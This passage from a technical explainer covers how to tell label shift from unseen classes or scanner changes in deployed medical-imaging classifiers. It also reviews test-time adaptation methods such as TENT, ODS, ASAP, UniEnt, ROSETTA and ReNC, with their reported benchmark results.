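This method assumes label shift and doesn't test for it. In simulations, Evans and G'Sell raised the share of one class from 40% to 70% and also moved the inputs within each class. The table compares the method's average delay with that of a general change test on the same classifier outputs.

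| Average inputs of the two classes after the change | CUSUM | General test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (pure label shift) | 29 | 35 |
| Each a third of the way towards the other | 70 | 64 |
| Both at the midpoint | 184 | 92 |
| Past each other | 541 | 177 |

In the last case, CUSUM took longer to detect the change than the average time between its false alarms. It can also raise an alarm for the wrong reason. If the X-ray network outputs only two values, R depends only on how many films get each value, so if it labels 28% of films as pneumonia, the effect on R is the same whatever the cause.

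### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the clinic has confirmed that the network now labels 28% of its films as pneumonia. As shown earlier, this rate could come from an outbreak in which 31% of films show pneumonia. It could also occur if 8% of films show pneumonia and another 20% show a new disease, and the network labels 90% of the new-disease films as pneumonia.

The share of films that the OOD detector flags is a second signal. The detector falsely flags 3% of healthy films and 23% of pneumonia films, so the outbreak by itself would raise the flagged share to about 9%. With the new disease, the known classes contribute 4 percentage points, and the rest depends on how many of the new films the detector catches.

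| | Before | Outbreak | New disease, 60% flagged | New disease, 26% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pneumonia | 12.5% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Flagged as OOD | 5% | 9% | 16% | 9% |

If the detector flags 16% of 1,000 films, label shift is a poor explanation, because it would produce a rate of only 9%. Even if the hospital measured the 23% flag rate on only 100 pneumonia films, that adds 1.3 percentage points of standard error to the expected rate, too little to explain the gap. A single day's 50 films are too few to tell the two explanations apart, since label shift would produce about 5 flags and unfamiliar inputs about 8.

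If the share flagged is 9%, the hospital can't exclude either cause. A detector could realistically flag only 26% of new-disease films, since maximum softmax caught only about a third of OOD inputs in the benchmark average quoted earlier. It would then flag 10.7% of all films, and the 1.6-point difference from the outbreak's 9% could easily be chance.

An excess of flags can come from a new scanner as well as from a new disease. The scanner could make healthy films look unfamiliar and raise the network's false-positive rate from 5% to 22%. The network would then also label 28% of films as pneumonia, with no change in the patients.

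### Using the full distribution of scores

The two percentages discard most of the information in the network's outputs. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the label shift assumption with a kernel two-sample test that compares the target data with the source data, after weighting the source data by the estimated importance weights. The test compares the averages of many functions of the inputs at once. If only the class proportions have changed, all of these averages should match, apart from sampling error.

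The comparison has to include something that the estimate didn't use. BBSE sets its weights so that the shares of predicted labels match, so comparing those shares again would reveal nothing.

In the earlier PULSE example, 30% of pneumonia films and 5% of new-disease films got a pneumonia probability above 99%. Out of 1,000 films, 34 would exceed that threshold when the new disease appears, compared with about 92 in the outbreak. An operator can therefore use this count to tell the two causes apart, even when the detector flags 9% of films in both cases.

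It would also fail if about a third of the new-disease films exceeded 99%. Adding signals makes it less likely that a new disease matches pneumonia on all of them by chance, but one that looks just like pneumonia on film would match on every signal. This is a practical example of why the new class's share is not identifiable. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) warns that label shift and covariate shift assumptions cannot be verified without target labels. The kernel test can reject label shift, but a batch may pass only because it is too small or the features are too crude.

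### Labelling a few films

True diagnoses can quickly show which explanation is right, especially if the hospital samples from the films labelled as pneumonia, which account for the rise. In an outbreak, 88% of these films really show pneumonia and the rest are healthy. If a new disease is behind the rise, 64% of them show that disease, and doctors who diagnose five at random have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one case of it. If they sampled from all films instead, they would need 14 diagnoses for a 95% chance of finding a case, or 149 if the disease made up only 2% of films.

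The hospital would need a laboratory test or some other independent evidence for the diagnosis, because a doctor who has never seen the disease might also call it pneumonia from the film alone.

Rabanser and colleagues describe another way to choose films. They train a classifier to distinguish source images from target images, then show a person the images it most confidently assigns to the target. In an outbreak, these should be ordinary pneumonia films. On MNIST, many of the selected images were sixes drawn at a slightly different angle, which revealed an unexpected difference between the official training and test sets. This difference didn't harm the digit classifier.

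With a larger labelled sample, an operator can test each part of the distribution separately. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides tests for changes in p(x), p(y), p(x | y) and p(y | x). Under pure label shift, p(y) should change and p(x | y) should not. Testing p(y) requires fewer labels than testing how inputs and labels are related, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Testing p(x | y) requires enough examples of every class, and these take longer to collect when a class is rare. If 8% of patients have pneumonia, the hospital must diagnose about 250 patients to find 20 cases.

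### Using knowledge of the site

Some evidence comes from outside the model. An outbreak usually builds over days or weeks and shows up in laboratory results and at neighbouring hospitals. A scanner change happens on a known date and affects only the films from that machine. If the rise in pneumonia labels begins on the day of a software update, the hospital should check the update first.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline. Its method reproduces both on a labelled baseline to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. Separating the two generally improved both estimates on real datasets with simulated faults.

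### Identifying the type of shift in medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) automate part of this diagnosis in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. Their method needs no target labels to classify a change as prevalence shift (label shift), covariate shift or a mixture of the two. It combines Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's outputs with a kernel test on image features. The features come from a self-supervised network, which learns from images without labels and so keeps details that the diagnostic network may ignore.

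1. If neither kind of test finds a significant difference from the reference data, the method reports no shift.
2. Otherwise it estimates the new class proportions and resamples the reference data to match them.
3. It compares the image features again. If the difference is no longer significant, it reports prevalence shift.
4. If a difference remains, it checks the outputs. If they differed before the resampling and now match, it reports a mixture. If not, it reports covariate shift.

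Output tests were better than feature tests at detecting prevalence shift, but they caught fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women in chest X-rays. With 250 mammography examinations, output tests detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%.

Roschewitz and colleagues evaluated the method on four datasets: two of chest X-rays, one of mammograms, and one of retinal photographs. They created each shift by resampling real images and repeated each test 200 times.

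| True shift | Test images | Correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Mixture | 1,000 | 85% |

The method was less accurate on some datasets when both kinds of shift occurred together. With 1,000 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, it identified the shift correctly 77% of the time when both the prevalence of pneumonia and the mix of scanners changed, while on retinal photographs it was correct every time.

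These results suggest that a hospital taking 50 films a day could often distinguish an outbreak from a new scanner within a few weeks. But the experiments included no unseen disease, and the method has no category for one. In the clinic's new-disease example, it would estimate a pneumonia share of 31% and resample the reference films to match. The outputs would then agree, but the features probably would not, so the method would report a mixture, as it should for an outbreak combined with a new scanner. With too few films to detect the difference in features, it would report prevalence shift, because step 3 treats a non-significant result as evidence that nothing else has changed.

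### COVID-19 in a hospital's X-rays

COVID-19 gave researchers a real case of an unseen disease. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. Their network predicted 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19. The team repeatedly compared 500 recent X-rays with 500 earlier ones, using a kernel test on image features and network outputs together.

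The test detected the start and end of the first wave with a delay. The network's average AUROC hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only this figure would have had no warning. This stability is unsurprising because the AUROC was calculated only for the 14 known findings, using labels extracted automatically from the radiologists' reports.

The test couldn't show what had changed, and there was more than one change. A previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs rapidly became more common from March 2020. Meanwhile, public health rules reduced visits for other diseases, so the proportions of the known classes probably shifted as well. Kore and colleagues conclude that there is no trustworthy automated way to find the cause of such a change.

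Their simulated shifts also show that sensitivity varies widely. With 4,000 films in each set, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in those over 65. With 500 films, it detected no significant increase in male patients, even when half the films were replaced with films of men. Roschewitz and colleagues detected changes in the sex balance 85% of the time with only 250 films. They used different image features, which may explain much of the difference, so a hospital should measure a test's sensitivity on its own films before relying on a negative result.

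### Deciding what an alarm means

A detected change may be harmless. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, applied 30 kinds of image alteration to chest X-rays and monitored two classifiers with batches of 200. A test on internal features raised an alarm for 97% of the conditions and a test on outputs for 52%. They also changed the features in six cases without changing any output. The feature test raised an alarm in all six and the output test in none.

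Stable outputs don't guarantee safety, though. If the network labelled 12.5% of new-disease films as pneumonia, the overall share of pneumonia labels wouldn't change, but all of those patients would still get a wrong answer. An operator who gets a feature alarm while outputs are stable should therefore look at some films, even if the alarm doesn't justify changing the model.

Some monitors are designed to raise alarms only for harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, which needs neither target labels nor the training data once it is running. But *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without target labels always depends on an assumption about the type of shift. At the clinic, for example, the same counts of predicted labels could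 mean the network is right about 90% of the time, if the 28% comes from an outbreak, or about 75% of the time, if it comes from the new disease.

Safety guidance, like some OOD papers, doesn't always separate label shift from the arrival of unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues define label shift in the usual way, but their example is the addition of a new class, so a monitoring plan based on that example could group the two causes together.

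Responsibility for the diagnosis may also be split between the manufacturer and the hospital. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. The manufacturer knows the model and can run the shift tests, but the hospital has the laboratory results and the scanner log. A useful plan would name who supplies each piece of evidence after an alarm, and how quickly.

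Until the cause is known, the hospital can leave the network's probabilities uncorrected and have doctors check the films it labels as pneumonia. In an outbreak, delaying the correction by a few days does little harm, since the uncorrected network still classifies about nine films in ten correctly. If the cause is a new disease, the doctors checking those films would find most of the patients who have it.

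## What happens when a model adapts itself during operation?

In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on unlabelled inputs. This can help it recover from a change in the inputs' appearance, such as one caused by a new scanner, but it can reduce accuracy when the class proportions change or unseen classes arrive. Common methods work best when each batch contains only known classes in roughly their usual proportions. Label shift alone doesn't change a fixed network's recall for each class, but it can change an adapting network's recall because the updates alter the network itself.

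### Two ways to adapt without labels

Many deep networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature z:

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here γ and β are learned constants, and μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. An ordinary network takes μ and σ from its training data, while the simplest form of test-time adaptation takes them from the current batch. If a new scanner raises a feature by 3 units on every film, the batch mean also rises by 3, and subtracting that mean removes the change.

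TENT, a method from 2021, also adjusts γ and β by gradient descent to lower the average entropy of the network's predictions:

H(x) = −Σ_y p(y | x) log p(y | x)

With two classes, entropy is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50%, 0.33 when one has 90%, and close to zero when the network is almost certain. Lowering entropy makes the network more confident in whichever class it already favours, which can help if most of its predictions are right.

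### How a skewed batch biases the update

Suppose a feature that measures cloudiness averages 0 in healthy films and 10 in pneumonia films, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class. In the source data, where 10% of films show pneumonia, the feature's mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3.6. A cut-off halfway between the classes, at 5, becomes 1.11 after normalisation, and 99% of pneumonia films exceed it.

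In the 50/50 clinic, the batch mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.4. The network still applies its cut-off of 1.11, so a film now needs a cloudiness of 11 to count as pneumonia. Only 31% of pneumonia films reach that level, although they look the same as before. In a batch that contains only pneumonia films, 13% are classified as pneumonia. Such a batch can occur even when the overall proportions are stable, for example if the clinic films a whole ward of pneumonia patients in one morning.

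Entropy minimisation favours the class that dominates the batch. Suppose the network can adjust only a constant b, which it adds to the pneumonia logit of every film. If g is a film's pneumonia logit minus its healthy logit, and p is its probability of pneumonia, gradient descent changes b in proportion to:

Σ_i g_i p_i (1 − p_i)

A film with a 10% probability of pneumonia contributes −0.20 to this sum, and a film with 80% contributes +0.22. If a batch has nine films at 10% and one at 80%, the sum is about −1.6, so b falls. Once b reaches −1.5, the film that started at 80% has a probability of 47%, and the network labels it healthy. Over many batches, the network may end up predicting healthy for every film.

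Many methods prevent this collapse by subtracting λH(p̄) from the loss, where p̄ is the average prediction over the batch. This term rewards predictions that are spread evenly over the classes. In a clinic where 90% of films are healthy, it pushes the network to predict pneumonia too often.

### How unseen classes damage later detection

Suppose the model gives a film of a new disease a 60% probability of pneumonia, and the hospital's detector flags films whose top probability is below 70%. The detector flags this film, but entropy minimisation then pushes its probability of pneumonia towards 100%. The update changes γ and β for every film, so the next film of the disease may start at 75% and not be flagged. Films of the new disease also change the batch mean and standard deviation.

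In *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) measured how OOD inputs affect adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. They used the most severe level and added an equal number of house-number photographs, corrupted in the same way, as OOD inputs. Without adaptation, the network classified 81.7% of the known images correctly, and its energy score had an AUROC of 0.779. Updating only the normalisation statistics raised these figures to 84.2% and 0.804, even though half the images were OOD. TENT, which also minimises entropy, lowered them to 79.4% and 0.654, so the decline in this test came from entropy minimisation.

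### ODS: tracking the class proportions

In *ODS*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when appearance and class proportions change together. They made one or several CIFAR-10-C classes two, five or ten times as common as the others. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Method | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.4% | 56.1% | 55.8% |
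| Updated normalisation statistics | 78.3% | 71.8% | 60.7% |
| TENT | 68.9% | 66.9% | 56.2% |
| NOTE | 78.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| NOTE with ODS | 81.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |

The unadapted network's accuracy hardly changes, so the losses in the next two rows come from the adaptation. Updating the normalisation statistics gains 22 points over no adaptation at the mildest skew, but only 5 at the most severe. NOTE, an earlier method, resists the skew by adjusting the normalisation for individual images and keeping a store of recent images balanced by predicted class.

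ODS can be added to NOTE, TENT or other methods. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the original network's predictions and adjusts them so that images with similar features get similar labels.
2. It estimates the class proportions w by counting the labels of recent images, 200 of them for ten classes.
3. It weights class k in the entropy loss in proportion to 1 − w_k. If 90% of films are healthy, healthy gets a weight of 0.1 and pneumonia 0.9.
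4. It combines the adapted network's prediction with the adjusted label from step 1.

Correcting the predictions in step 4 helped more than changing how the network adapts in the first three steps. When one or more classes were ten times as common, the first three steps raised TENT's accuracy from 56.2% to 59.0%, and step 4 raised it further to 66.0%. With NOTE, the first three steps made no difference.

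The problem is smaller when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100-C, updating the normalisation statistics gave an accuracy of about 53% at every level of skew. A class that is ten times as common as each of the others makes up 53% of the images when there are ten classes, but only 9% when there are 100.

ODS assumes that the source classes were balanced, so the X-ray clinic would have to modify it. ODS also assigns every input to a known class, and the experiments included no unseen classes. Films of a new disease would distort w, just as they distort other estimates of class proportions.

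### ASAP: changing the learning rate

An adapting network also needs a suitable learning rate, which sets the size of each update. A low rate responds slowly to an outbreak, while a high one makes the network unstable. Park, Joe and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, set the rate at each step from the change in the network's outputs:

η = η_min + d · (η_max − η_min)

Here d is the cosine distance between the current softmax output and the previous one. If the clinic's average output moves from 90% healthy to 50% healthy, d is 0.22. If the learning rate can range from 0.000005 to 0.0001, this shift raises it to about five times its minimum.

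ASAP estimates the class proportions by inverting the confusion matrix, as in BBSE. It then minimises the average source loss of each class, weighted by those estimates, rather than entropy. It needs labelled source data for both steps, but no target labels.

Park and colleagues started with classes in equal proportions and moved towards a single class in four patterns: a steady change, a wave, sudden alternation and random switching. On CIFAR-10, ASAP's accuracy was between 76.5% and 77.7% for all four. ATLAS, which runs several learners at different rates, reached 59.7% to 61.3% and took about three times as long. The comparison didn't include an unadapted network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy ASAP gained by adapting.

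These tests changed only the class proportions. The images were uncorrupted and contained no unseen classes, so there are no results for CIFAR-10-C. An unseen class could also raise ASAP's learning rate by changing the network's outputs. In the clinic where a new disease makes up 20% of films, BBSE estimates a pneumonia share of 31% instead of 8%. ASAP would make the network adapt faster to the wrong proportions.

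ASAP also has a weakness when the proportions change once and then stay at their new level. The distance d is large at the moment of change but small afterwards, so ASAP returns to a low learning rate whether or not the network has finished adapting.

### UniEnt: treating the two groups differently

Gao and colleagues' method, UniEnt, tries to keep OOD inputs out of entropy minimisation. It scores each input by the cosine similarity between the original network's features for that input and the nearest class prototype. The prototypes are the original network's final-layer weights. UniEnt then uses EM to fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores in the batch. It treats inputs that more probably belong to the higher-scoring Gaussian as known and the rest as OOD.

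The loss to minimise is:

L = H_known − λ_1 H_OOD − λ_2 H(p̄)

H_known and H_OOD are the average entropies of the two groups. The network becomes more confident on inputs that seem familiar and less confident on the others. A variant, UniEnt+, replaces the hard split with the probability that each input belongs to the higher-scoring curve.

With TENT on CIFAR-10-C, excluding presumed OOD images from entropy minimisation raised accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0% and AUROC from 0.654 to 0.818. Adding a term that raises the entropy of those images increased AUROC further, to 0.923, but lowered accuracy to 84.3%.

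The term that favours balanced predictions can also reduce accuracy. When Gao and colleagues combined UniEnt with OSTTA, another adaptation method, raising the term's weight λ_2 from 0.1 to 1.0 cut accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 58.7% to 43.9%. The drop could be larger where the true classes are unbalanced, but they didn't test that.

The experiments varied the share of OOD images from 17% to 50% of the data. Over this range, UniEnt's combined score for classification and detection on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 56% and 58%, while TENT's fell from 48% to 42%. The experiments changed the images' appearance and the known share ρ, but not the proportions of the known classes.

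### When a rare known class forms the second group

UniEnt estimates the size of each group rather than assuming a fixed share of OOD inputs, but it still assumes that every batch contains two groups and that the lower-scoring one is OOD. A rare known class can break this assumption, because a network trained on few examples of a class often represents it poorly.

Suppose a batch has 180 healthy films with similarity scores around 0.8 and 20 pneumonia films with scores around 0.5. Scores within each class have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the batch contains no unseen disease. UniEnt's two fitted curves would match the two classes, so it would treat about 18 of the 20 pneumonia films as OOD, along with one healthy film. It would then train the network to make less confident predictions on pneumonia films, so later ones would be more likely to trigger false alarms.

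In a batch of 200 films, the lowest OOD share in the experiments, 17%, would mean 33 OOD films. At the clinic's usual 2%, there would be four, which a rare known class can easily outnumber and which might have little effect on the fitted curves.

The hospital could check for this problem by fitting the same mixture to its labelled source films. If those films already form two groups, a second group in the target is not evidence of a new disease. Where possible, the check should use source films that match the target films in appearance and class mix, since both can change the scores.

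### The trade-off between accuracy and detection

Separating the groups is difficult even when OOD inputs are common. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with several scores. A two-curve mixture correctly classified 74.7% of images as known or OOD on CIFAR-10-C and 55.4% on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet. Entropy or energy reached at most 76.0% and 67.1%, using the best possible threshold, which requires the true labels. With the mixture, at least a quarter of the images would therefore get the wrong update, making the network more confident on some OOD images and less confident on some known ones.

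They also found that entropy minimisation lengthens the feature vectors of all inputs. Ignoring the bias term, the logit for class y is:

ℓ_y = ‖w_y‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_y

Here w_y contains the final-layer weights for the class, z is the feature vector and θ_y is the angle between them. TENT doesn't change w_y, but it can raise confidence by making z longer. If an OOD image has logits of 2 and 1, doubling the length of z without changing its direction gives 4 and 2. The top probability then rises from 73% to 88%, and the energy falls from −2.3 to −4.1.

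Their method, ROSETTA, still divides each batch into presumed known and presumed OOD inputs, and still minimises the entropy of the known group. It replaces entropy maximisation with two other terms:

L = L_known + γ_1 · average(1 − cos(z, m_y)) + γ_2 · average(‖z‖_1)

L_known contains the entropy of the presumed known inputs and a term that favours balanced predictions. The cosine term turns the features of these inputs towards m_y, a running prototype for their predicted class. The last term shortens the feature vectors of presumed OOD inputs by reducing the sum of the absolute values of their entries.

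The table compares no adaptation, updated normalisation statistics, and methods built on TENT. Each cell gives accuracy on known images, AUROC and FPR95. For ImageNet-C, the OOD images were corrupted photographs from ImageNet-O, which shows objects outside the ImageNet classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7%, 0.779, 79.5% | 53.3%, 0.606, 95.0% | 28.2%, 0.496, 94.7% |
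| Updated statistics | 84.2%, 0.804, 76.8% | 57.2%, 0.725, 84.3% | 43.6%, 0.559, 93.4% |
| TENT | 79.4%, 0.654, 95.9% | 54.7%, 0.650, 94.8% | 45.8%, 0.513, 96.5% |
| UniEnt | 84.3%, 0.923, 36.7% | 59.1%, 0.893, 51.1% | 47.5%, 0.563, 95.2% |
| UniEnt+ | 84.0%, 0.932, 32.7% | 58.6%, 0.914, 41.1% | 46.9%, 0.559, 95.1% |
| ROSETTA | 84.3%, 0.938, 29.9% | 59.4%, 0.915, 37.3% | 48.0%, 0.574, 95.1% |

ROSETTA's gains over UniEnt+ are small, and it still trades accuracy against OOD detection. On CIFAR-10-C, ROSETTA without its last term had an accuracy of 85.7% and an AUROC of 0.856. Adding the term raised AUROC to 0.938 but lowered accuracy to 84.3%. When Zhao and colleagues built the methods on OSTTA instead of TENT, UniEnt+ detected OOD images better than ROSETTA on both CIFAR datasets.

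On ImageNet-C, every method accepted at least 93% of OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, which is little better than chance. Adaptation greatly improved classification there but not OOD detection.

AUROC and FPR95 may also overstate how well detection will work in deployment. Computing FPR95 involves resetting the threshold for the adapted network, using images known to be ID. If a hospital keeps the threshold it set before adaptation, its rates of false alarms and missed detections could change as the network updates.

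These experiments used Gao and colleagues' set-up. They combined corruption with unseen classes and did not vary the proportions of the known classes.

### ReNC: updating the class prototypes

*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds on neural collapse, a pattern seen late in the training of many classifiers. The features of each class cluster tightly around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and each average points in the same direction as the final-layer weights for its class. The weights can therefore serve as class prototypes when the training data are unavailable.

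Their method, ReNC, scores each input by its cosine distance from the nearest prototype. They criticise UniEnt's mixture because the real score distributions aren't symmetric bell curves. ReNC instead chooses the threshold that makes the scores on each side as similar to one another as possible. It then minimises a loss on the accepted inputs:

L = average entropy + λ · KL(p̄, uniform) + average distance to nearest prototype

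ReNC also moves the prototypes towards the new features, but only for classes that appear in the current batch. This matters on ImageNet-C, where a batch is too small to include all 1,000 classes.

The table shows results with house numbers as the OOD images. Each cell gives the share of known images that the method both accepted and classified correctly, then the share of OOD images it rejected.

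| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.5%, 90.9% | 26.3%, 91.7% | 11.6%, 82.0% |
| TENT with ReNC's filter | 70.8%, 82.9% | 32.1%, 95.2% | 17.3%, 78.8% |
| UniEnt | 68.5%, 80.3% | 31.4%, 94.5% | 14.8%, 82.9% |
| ReNC | 77.0%, 91.5% | 41.0%, 78.2% | 36.7%, 97.9% |

ReNC did best on both measures on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C, it classified more known images correctly than the unadapted network but rejected fewer OOD ones. The strong result on ImageNet-C is consistent with the near-chance detection in Zhao and colleagues' tests, because ReNC was tested on house numbers, which look much less like ImageNet photographs than the ImageNet-O objects in Zhao and colleagues' tests do.

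ReNC does not assume bell curves, but it still divides every batch in two. It could also reject the pneumonia films in the earlier batch of 180 healthy and 20 pneumonia films. If all 200 films were healthy and their scores followed a single bell curve, the best threshold would fall in the middle, and ReNC would reject about half the films. Lin and colleagues report stable results for ratios of OOD to known images from 0.2 to 1, but they report no test without OOD images.

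They use "label distribution shift" to mean unseen classes arriving, and didn't deliberately vary the proportions of the known ones. Small batches still had uneven class proportions by chance, especially on ImageNet-C. The KL term pushes the average prediction for each batch towards equal classes, so it could do harm in a lasting outbreak. Its weight λ was at most 0.1 in the reported tests, which may limit the effect.

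### Changing proportions and unseen classes together

The table shows what changed in each set of adaptation experiments.

| Method | Appearance | Proportions of known classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | Changed | Varied | None |
| ASAP | Unchanged | Varied | None |
| UniEnt | Changed | Not varied | Present |
| ROSETTA | Changed | Not varied | Present |
| ReNC | Changed | Not deliberately varied | Present |

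None of these experiments deliberately varied the known classes' proportions while also including unseen classes, and label shift and unseen classes can make each other's effects worse. Suppose a batch from a pneumonia outbreak contains 80 healthy films, 80 pneumonia films and 40 films of a new disease that resembles pneumonia. If ODS labels 36 of the 40 as pneumonia and gets the other films right, it estimates a pneumonia share of 58%, when the true share among the known classes is 50%. If pneumonia and the new disease both score lower than healthy films, UniEnt may put all 120 into its OOD group, which would make the network less sure about pneumonia.

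Running both methods wouldn't necessarily solve this. ODS needs the OOD films removed before it counts the classes, while UniEnt needs information on whether a low-scoring group is a known class that has become more common. The same circular problem arises when estimating class proportions with an unseen class present.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested label shift and unseen classes in separate experiments on language models that choose from a fixed list of options. When they resampled news articles with imbalance ratios of 10 and 100, the unadapted Qwen3-4B model classified 92.3% and 86.3% correctly, respectively. They then gave the same model customer requests, half of which fitted none of the listed topics, with "none of the above" as an option. It chose correctly 86.8% of the time.

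The adaptation experiments by Saeed and colleagues included unseen classes but no stage in which class proportions changed. Unlike the image methods, SHIFT-JEV adapts on labelled batches. It keeps an update only if a sign test on held-out examples gives a p-value below 0.10 and accuracy on earlier data falls by no more than 5 points. An update that corrects 10 predictions and makes 4 correct ones wrong would pass the sign test, with a p-value of 0.09. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B model, SHIFT-JEV reached 70.5% accuracy and beat the alternatives in every run. On Qwen3-4B, its accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than theirs, which the researchers attribute to the strict test.

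A hospital could use a similar test before accepting an update, but overall accuracy can hide damage to a rare class. If 8 of 80 labelled films show pneumonia, an update could correct the classification of 10 healthy films, newly misclassify 4 pneumonia films and still pass, even though recall for pneumonia would have fallen by 50 percentage points. On earlier data with 10% pneumonia, the same fall in recall would lower accuracy by only 5 points, which is within the permitted limit. The hospital should therefore check recall for each class separately and keep a copy of the original network so it can undo a harmful update.
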